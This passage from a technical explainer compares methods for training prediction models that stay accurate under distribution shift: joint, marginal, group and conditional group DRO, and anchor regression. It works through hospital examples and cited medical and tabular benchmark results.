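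This doesn't contradict the theory, which says that a model with only causal inputs is best if the other relationships may change without limit. Patients over 75 differ from younger ones in many ways, but a symptom that signals danger at 70 probably still does at 80, so leaving it out reduces accuracy with little benefit. The surgery estimator has most to offer for shifts such as a change in who gets a test, which can reverse what a test order indicates.

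## How do methods that train for the worst case differ?

Stable methods such as the surgery estimator remove an unstable relationship from the model completely. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) lets the model use the relationship as far as a chosen shift set allows. It solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Y,M_\theta(X))],$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. An evaluator takes the model as given and calculates only the supremum. DRO searches for the model with the lowest supremum, so it minimizes the quantity that worst-case evaluation measures.

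Training against different shift sets can produce quite different models from the same data. In the earlier hospital example with four kinds of patient, 20% of patients are sick, and clinicians test 10% of the healthy and 60% of the sick. Suppose a model's only input is whether clinicians ordered the test, the loss is squared error and α is 0.5. The last column gives each model's worst-case loss when test ordering shifts and disease status stays fixed.

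| What may shift in training | Predicted risk, tested | Predicted risk, untested | Loss at this hospital | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 60% | 10% | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| Test ordering, with disease status fixed | 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| The model's features (marginal DRO) | 60% | 10% | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| Features and outcome (joint DRO) | 60% | 27% | 0.142 | 0.196 |
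| The mix of the four kinds of patient (group DRO) | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the developer trains against shifts in test ordering at α = 0.5, the model ignores the order. The shift set then includes the hospital from the earlier example where an order carries no information about disease, and no model that sees only the order can achieve a loss below 0.160 there. At α = 0.8, the best model still uses the order, predicting 50% with an order and 12.5% without one. Its worst-case loss is 0.1375, only slightly below the ordinary model's 0.140, and its loss at the training hospital rises only from 0.120 to 0.1225. The developer's choice of α therefore determines how much accuracy the model gives up.

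### Joint DRO and mislabelled patients

Joint DRO lets the features and the outcome shift together. By the duality from the evaluation setting, its objective is the CVaR of the individual losses:

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell_\theta-\eta)_+\big]+\eta.$$

This is easy to compute, since training adds only one parameter, η, and needs no estimate of the conditional loss. But the shift set is very broad. In the example, the worst half of the patients includes everyone who is sick, so joint DRO optimizes for a hospital where 40% of patients have the disease, which raises the prediction for untested patients to 27%. If only test ordering changes, the model is hardly safer than the ordinary one. With the 0-or-1 loss, joint DRO has no benefit, because its objective depends only on the overall error rate.

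Joint DRO also gives extra weight to mistakes in the data, because a patient with a wrongly recorded outcome tends to have a high loss. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict how long patients survive. The method first reduces the weight of suspicious cases, then looks for the worst subgroup among the rest. When the total loss is a sum over patients, this amounts to discarding the fraction ε of patients with the highest losses and averaging the worst fraction α of the remaining losses. For the ten losses used earlier to explain CVaR, discarding the highest one lowers the result at α = 0.2 from 1.15 to 0.96. But the discarded patients may have correct records and belong to a small group that the model serves badly.

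### Marginal DRO

Duchi and colleagues avoid selecting on chance by averaging the loss first. Their marginal DRO trains against covariate shift only:

$$\min_{\theta,\eta}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_\theta(X)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta,\qquad \mu_\theta(X)=\mathbb{E}[\ell_\theta\mid X].$$

For a fixed θ, this is the worst-case loss with every feature in $W$ and no invariant variables.

In the table, marginal DRO produces the same model as ordinary training. The ordinary model already makes the best possible prediction for each group, 60% for tested patients and 10% for untested ones, so it has the lowest conditional loss for every value of $X$. The worst-case loss can't fall when conditional losses rise, so no other model has a lower worst case at any α. In general, marginal DRO can improve on ordinary training only if the model is too simple to fit every kind of patient at once, or if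 there is too little data to learn the best prediction for each.

The earlier regression line through the origin was too simple in this sense, because the data formed a V and a single line can fit only one arm well. Duchi and colleagues repeated that simulation with more features and larger samples. They trained at α = 0.3, although the minority made up 15% of the data. For every subgroup size they tested, marginal DRO's loss was at most 1.2 times that of the best model for the two groups.

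The argument fails when the loss depends on a variable that the selection rule can use but the model can't. Disease status is such a variable when test ordering shifts, which is why training against ordering shifts changed the model in the example and marginal DRO didn't.

### Why training is harder than evaluating

An evaluator estimates the conditional loss once, because the model never changes. During training, every update to θ changes the losses, and with them the conditional loss $\mu_\theta$. Gradient descent may make thousands of updates, and a developer can't run a careful regression after each one. A patient has only one outcome, but when a data set has several outcomes for each input, averaging their losses estimates the conditional loss directly. For example, Duchi and colleagues use a data set of word pairs in which 13 people rated the similarity of each pair.

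Duchi and colleagues therefore work with the selection rule instead of the conditional loss, using the identity

$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu_\theta(X)-\eta)_+]=\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\mathbb{E}[h(X)(\ell_\theta-\eta)].$$

On a finite data set, nearly every patient has a unique combination of features, so an unrestricted rule could select patients by their individual losses. This would turn the method back into joint DRO. The rule must therefore vary smoothly, so that similar patients get similar weights.

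They also replace the average excess over the threshold with the square root of the average squared excess, which gives an upper bound on the original objective. Apart from a small technical constant, the resulting program is

$$\min_{\theta,\eta,B\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\ell_i-\frac1n\sum_j(B_{ij}-B_{ji})-\eta\Big)_+^2}+\frac{c}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|X_i-X_j\|\,B_{ij}\right]+\eta.$$

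Each $B_{ij}$ transfers some of patient $i$'s loss to patient $j$, with a penalty that grows with the distance between their features. If one patient has a high loss and similar patients have low ones, the program can spread the high loss with little penalty until it falls below the threshold. Spreading a cluster of high losses incurs a larger penalty, so the cluster stays above the threshold and affects the model. The constant $c$ sets the size of the penalty. With no penalty, all the losses average out and the program becomes ordinary training, while with a very large penalty, no loss moves and the program becomes joint DRO. To allow for an unrecorded variable that affects the loss, Duchi and colleagues add a fixed penalty to every transfer, which moves the method closer to joint DRO.

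This program has a transfer variable for every pair of patients, or 100 million variables for 10,000 patients. Li and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* that full-batch training requires solving a program of this size at every gradient step.

A second problem is the number of features, $d$. In the version above, the guarantee for the trained model improves only at a rate of $n^{-1/(d+1)}$. With ten features, a thousand times as many patients would reduce the error by a factor of less than two. But in simulations with up to ten features, marginal DRO was substantially better than ordinary training and joint DRO from about 500 cases. With 50 features, it was better than both once there were more than 1,000 cases. Duchi and colleagues suspect that their guarantee is too pessimistic.

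A third difficulty is that deep networks can overfit. A large enough network can bring the loss on almost every training patient close to zero. Every subgroup of the training data then also has a loss close to zero, so a worst-case criterion has nothing left to improve, even if the network fails badly on some new patients. An evaluator avoids this by using patients the network hasn't seen. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of evaluation, since developers can train a model in whatever way works best and check it afterwards.

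### Group DRO and conditional group DRO

If the developer can name the groups in advance, training becomes much easier. Group DRO minimizes the highest average loss over $K$ groups,

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{k=1}^K q_k\,\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell_\theta],\qquad q_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k q_k=1,$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution within group $k$. The program needs one weight per group instead of one transfer per pair of patients. The maximum always falls on the worst group, so the model is ready for any mix of the groups.

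Requiring a model to do well on any mix of groups can be very demanding. If the groups are the four kinds of patient, the shift set includes one hospital where every patient is sick and untested and another where every patient is healthy and untested. A model that can't tell these patients apart does best in the worst case by predicting 50% for everyone. More informative features would make the result less extreme.

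Group DRO treats features and outcomes as a package, since each group keeps its own distribution of both. A hospital that wants a model for its own patients may already have their features and lack only their outcomes. Conditional group DRO, which *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* introduces, makes use of those features:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{k=1}^K q_k\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P_k(Y\mid X)}[\ell_\theta].$$

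Here $Q_X$ is the target hospital's distribution of features, and each $P_k(Y\mid X)$ comes from a source hospital with recorded outcomes. The assumption is almost the reverse of marginal DRO's, because the features' distribution stays fixed and the outcome given the features may change. Changes of this kind account for most of the large drops in the WhyShift data. However, the method assumes that the target's distribution of outcomes given the features is a mixture of the sources' distributions, with the same proportions for every patient. If patients with certain features have a 10% risk at one source and a 30% risk at the other, the method covers a target risk of 20% but not 40%.

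In this example, if all patients have those features, any prediction below 50% has its highest loss on the mixture with a 30% risk, so conditional group DRO predicts 30%. The source with the less predictable outcomes determines the model, even if the target is more like the other source.

In a simulation with two data sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO and ordinary training, whatever the proportion of each source in the data. The simulation measured the loss that conditional group DRO minimizes, so it was bound to favour that method.

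### Anchor regression

All these methods reweight relationships already in the data. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters, 2018) introduced a method for linear models that covers some changes beyond those relationships. It assumes that a new environment pushes the variables up or down. An anchor is a variable, such as the hospital, that causes these pushes. Like IRM, the method learns from differences between environments, but the developer also chooses how strong a future push the model should handle.

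In environment $e$, the mean squared error of a linear model with coefficients $b$ is the square of the average residual, $m_e(b)^2$, plus the variance of the residuals around that average, $s_e^2(b)$. A push changes the average residual, while the variance reflects noise. Anchor regression gives the two parts different weights:

$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,s_e^2(b)+\gamma\sum_e w_e\,m_e(b)^2,$$

where $w_e$ is the environment's share of the data. At γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares.

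The objective equals the highest expected squared error over a set of shifts. This set is an ellipsoid that reaches furthest in the directions where the training environments differ most, and its radius grows with √γ. The guarantee requires that the linear relationships stay the same and that the noise follow its average distribution in the training data. Londschien (2026) proves in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that the guarantee holds even if the amount of noise differs between training environments.

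In one of Londschien's examples, a hidden cause raises both a feature and the outcome, and the feature's average varies between environments with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the feature's true effect on the outcome is 1. Ordinary regression estimates 1.33 because it attributes part of the hidden cause's effect to the feature, while anchor regression with γ = 10 estimates 1.08. Anchor regression has a higher mean squared error on the training data, 1.85 compared with 1.67. But if a new environment shifts the feature by 3, which is just inside the set of shifts covered by γ = 10, anchor regression's error is 1.91 and ordinary regression's is 2.56.

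Improvements on real data have been smaller. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), Londschien, Burger, Rätsch and Bühlmann predicted patients' creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead in databases the models weren't trained on. Boosted trees with an anchor penalty reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in a paediatric one. A linear version reduced it by 1% to 3% in three databases. A 3% lower squared error makes the typical error only about 1.5% smaller, though the researchers consider even these reductions substantial.

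### Rare pushes

The penalty in anchor regression averages over environments, so a large push in only a few of them barely affects the size of the ellipsoid. In another of Londschien's examples, 90% of the data come from environments that push one feature by 1 in either direction, and 10% come from environments that push a second feature by 3. The average squared push is 0.9 for both features. To cover the rare push, a developer has to raise γ to 10. This also protects the model against pushes of 3 in the first feature, which never happened, and that unnecessary protection makes it less accurate in the common environments.

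CVaR anchor regression replaces the average penalty with the average over the worst fraction α of environments:

$$\min_b\ \sum_e w_e\,s_e^2(b)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(m_e(b)^2\big).$$

With α = 0.1, CVaR anchor regression covers the rare push in the example at γ = 1. It resembles group DRO, but it reweights only the average residuals. Group DRO reweights the whole loss, so it can concentrate on a hospital with outcomes too noisy for any model to predict well. The drawback of CVaR anchor regression is that its bound assumes an average amount of noise, so the loss at a noisier hospital with the same push can exceed it.

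The extra parameter isn't always useful. If the pushes have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, lowering α has the same effect as raising γ but makes the estimate more variable. In Londschien's three simulations, where the pushes weren't elliptical or the linear model was wrong, smaller values of α consistently reduced the error when there were about 1,000 cases or more.

Londschien also trained models to predict New York taxi fares on about 6 million trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones at a similar overall error, for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. But the comparison highlights models with similar overall errors in April 2020. A developer in July 2019 wouldn't have known those errors and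 would have had to choose α and γ another way.

### A 2021 comparison on health records

Early evidence on group DRO in medicine was discouraging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the records of 212,140 hospital patients to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases, with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, then compared five versions of group DRO, separate models for each group, and balanced sampling with ordinary training on all patients.

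With few exceptions, no alternative beat ordinary training, either overall or in the worst group. For predicting deaths in the main hospital data, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.827 overall, ranging from 0.73 in the youngest and oldest groups to 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44. DRO's only improvement on this task was for patients aged 75 to 89, where it reduced calibration error, the gap between predicted risks and actual frequencies, by 0.0037. For readmission and intensive care, none of the alternatives was better. When the groups were age bands, DRO often made predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

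One reason may be that the loss depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how good the model is. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that predicted each group's death rate for everyone in it would have a cross-entropy of about 0.037 for the younger patients and 0.170 for the older ones. Group DRO would therefore concentrate on the older group even if the model's predictions for that group could not be improved. One of the five versions subtracts an estimate of this unavoidable loss, and it did the least damage when the groups were age bands.

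The results also fit the argument about marginal DRO. If a flexible model already makes nearly the best prediction for each kind of patient, a new training objective can improve its predictions only slightly. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better predictions for a badly served group may require more data on that group or less noisy measurements. But their test patients came from the same databases as the training patients, so they didn't test how the models would perform at a new hospital.

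### Adapting pretrained models for tables

More recent results are mixed, with some large gains. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) starts from TabPFN, a model pretrained on many synthetic tables. TabPFN predicts a new case by comparing it with labelled cases that the user supplies, giving the most relevant ones the most weight.

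Kim and colleagues retrain only a small network that adjusts these weights, with 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model's total. The method doesn't need group labels because it clusters TabPFN's internal representations of the cases separately for each outcome, then applies group DRO to the clusters. A second version splits the labelled cases into artificial sources and trains against mixtures of their predictions, much like conditional group DRO, while also allowing small changes in the features.

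In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, labelled cases from the same group made up 23% of the weight for a typical small-group case before adaptation and 56% after.

The benchmarks define four test groups by combining a yes-or-no attribute with the outcome. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on the worst of the four:

| Method | Five data sets | Income, same state | Income, different state |
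|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ordinary boosted trees) | 46.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| EIIL | 38.8 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| BPA | 52.1 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| SPARE | 52.0 | 67.3 | 63.4 |
| LSR | 51.7 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| GEORGE | 62.9 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Adapted TabPFN, clusters | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Adapted TabPFN, artificial sources | 69.3 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

EIIL, BPA, SPARE, LSR and GEORGE are older robust methods that also work without group labels. Four of the five beat XGBoost on the first five data sets, but only LSR beat it when the task was to predict incomes in a different state.

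The adapted models did better on average in every column, seemingly because of the training objective. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same 8,320 parameters to minimize the ordinary loss, worst-group accuracy on the five data sets was 47.3%, compared with 72.6% under group DRO.

The measure favours this kind of training, though, because the groups depend on the outcome, and a model that rarely predicts the less common outcome will do badly on at least one of them. Lowering the threshold for predicting that outcome would also help an ordinary model, and a similar effect may explain some of the gain. Adaptation also didn't help everywhere. In Massachusetts, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9% with clusters and to 72.8% with artificial sources.

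### Comparing the frameworks

An evaluator can run a worst-case subgroup search on a model trained with any of these methods, preferably using new data. The last column of the table shows whether the search covers the shift the method was meant to withstand. A search can support a claim of stability under unlimited shifts only up to the chosen α, and only for the kinds of cases in the data.

| Framework | What stays fixed | What may shift | How far | Data needed | Can a subgroup search check it? |
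|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction and invariant subsets | The outcome given the chosen features | The features | No limit | Several environments | Yes, with the chosen features as $W$ |
| IRM | The outcome given the learned representation | The representation and other features | No limit | Several environments | Partly, if the records include what changes |
| Surgery estimator | All other mechanisms | How the shifting variables arise | No limit | One data set and a causal graph | Yes, if the records include a suitable $Z$ |
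| Counterfactual normalization | The effects that the adjustment relies on | Unstable effects in the graph | No limit | One data set, a graph and the form of the effects | Yes, if the records include a suitable $Z$ |
| Decorrelation by reweighting | The outcome given the stable features | The features and their correlations | No limit | One data set | Yes, with the features as $W$ |
| Joint DRO | Nothing | Features and outcome | Weights up to 1/α | One data set | Yes, but the bound is rarely informative |
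| Marginal DRO | The outcome given the features | The features | Weights up to 1/α | One data set | Yes, it measures the same quantity |
| Group DRO | The distribution within each group | The sizes of the groups | Any mix | Group labels, or estimated groups | Yes, with the group as $W$ |
| Conditional group DRO | The target's features | The outcome given the features | Any mixture of the sources | Labelled sources and unlabelled target data | Partly, with the source as $W$ and the features as $Z$ |
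| Anchor regression | Linear relationships and average noise | The averages of the variables | An ellipsoid that grows with γ | Several environments | Only for pushes already in the data |
| CVaR anchor regression | Linear relationships and average noise | The averages of the variables | Further in the directions of rare pushes | Several environments, some with rare pushes | Only for pushes already in the data |
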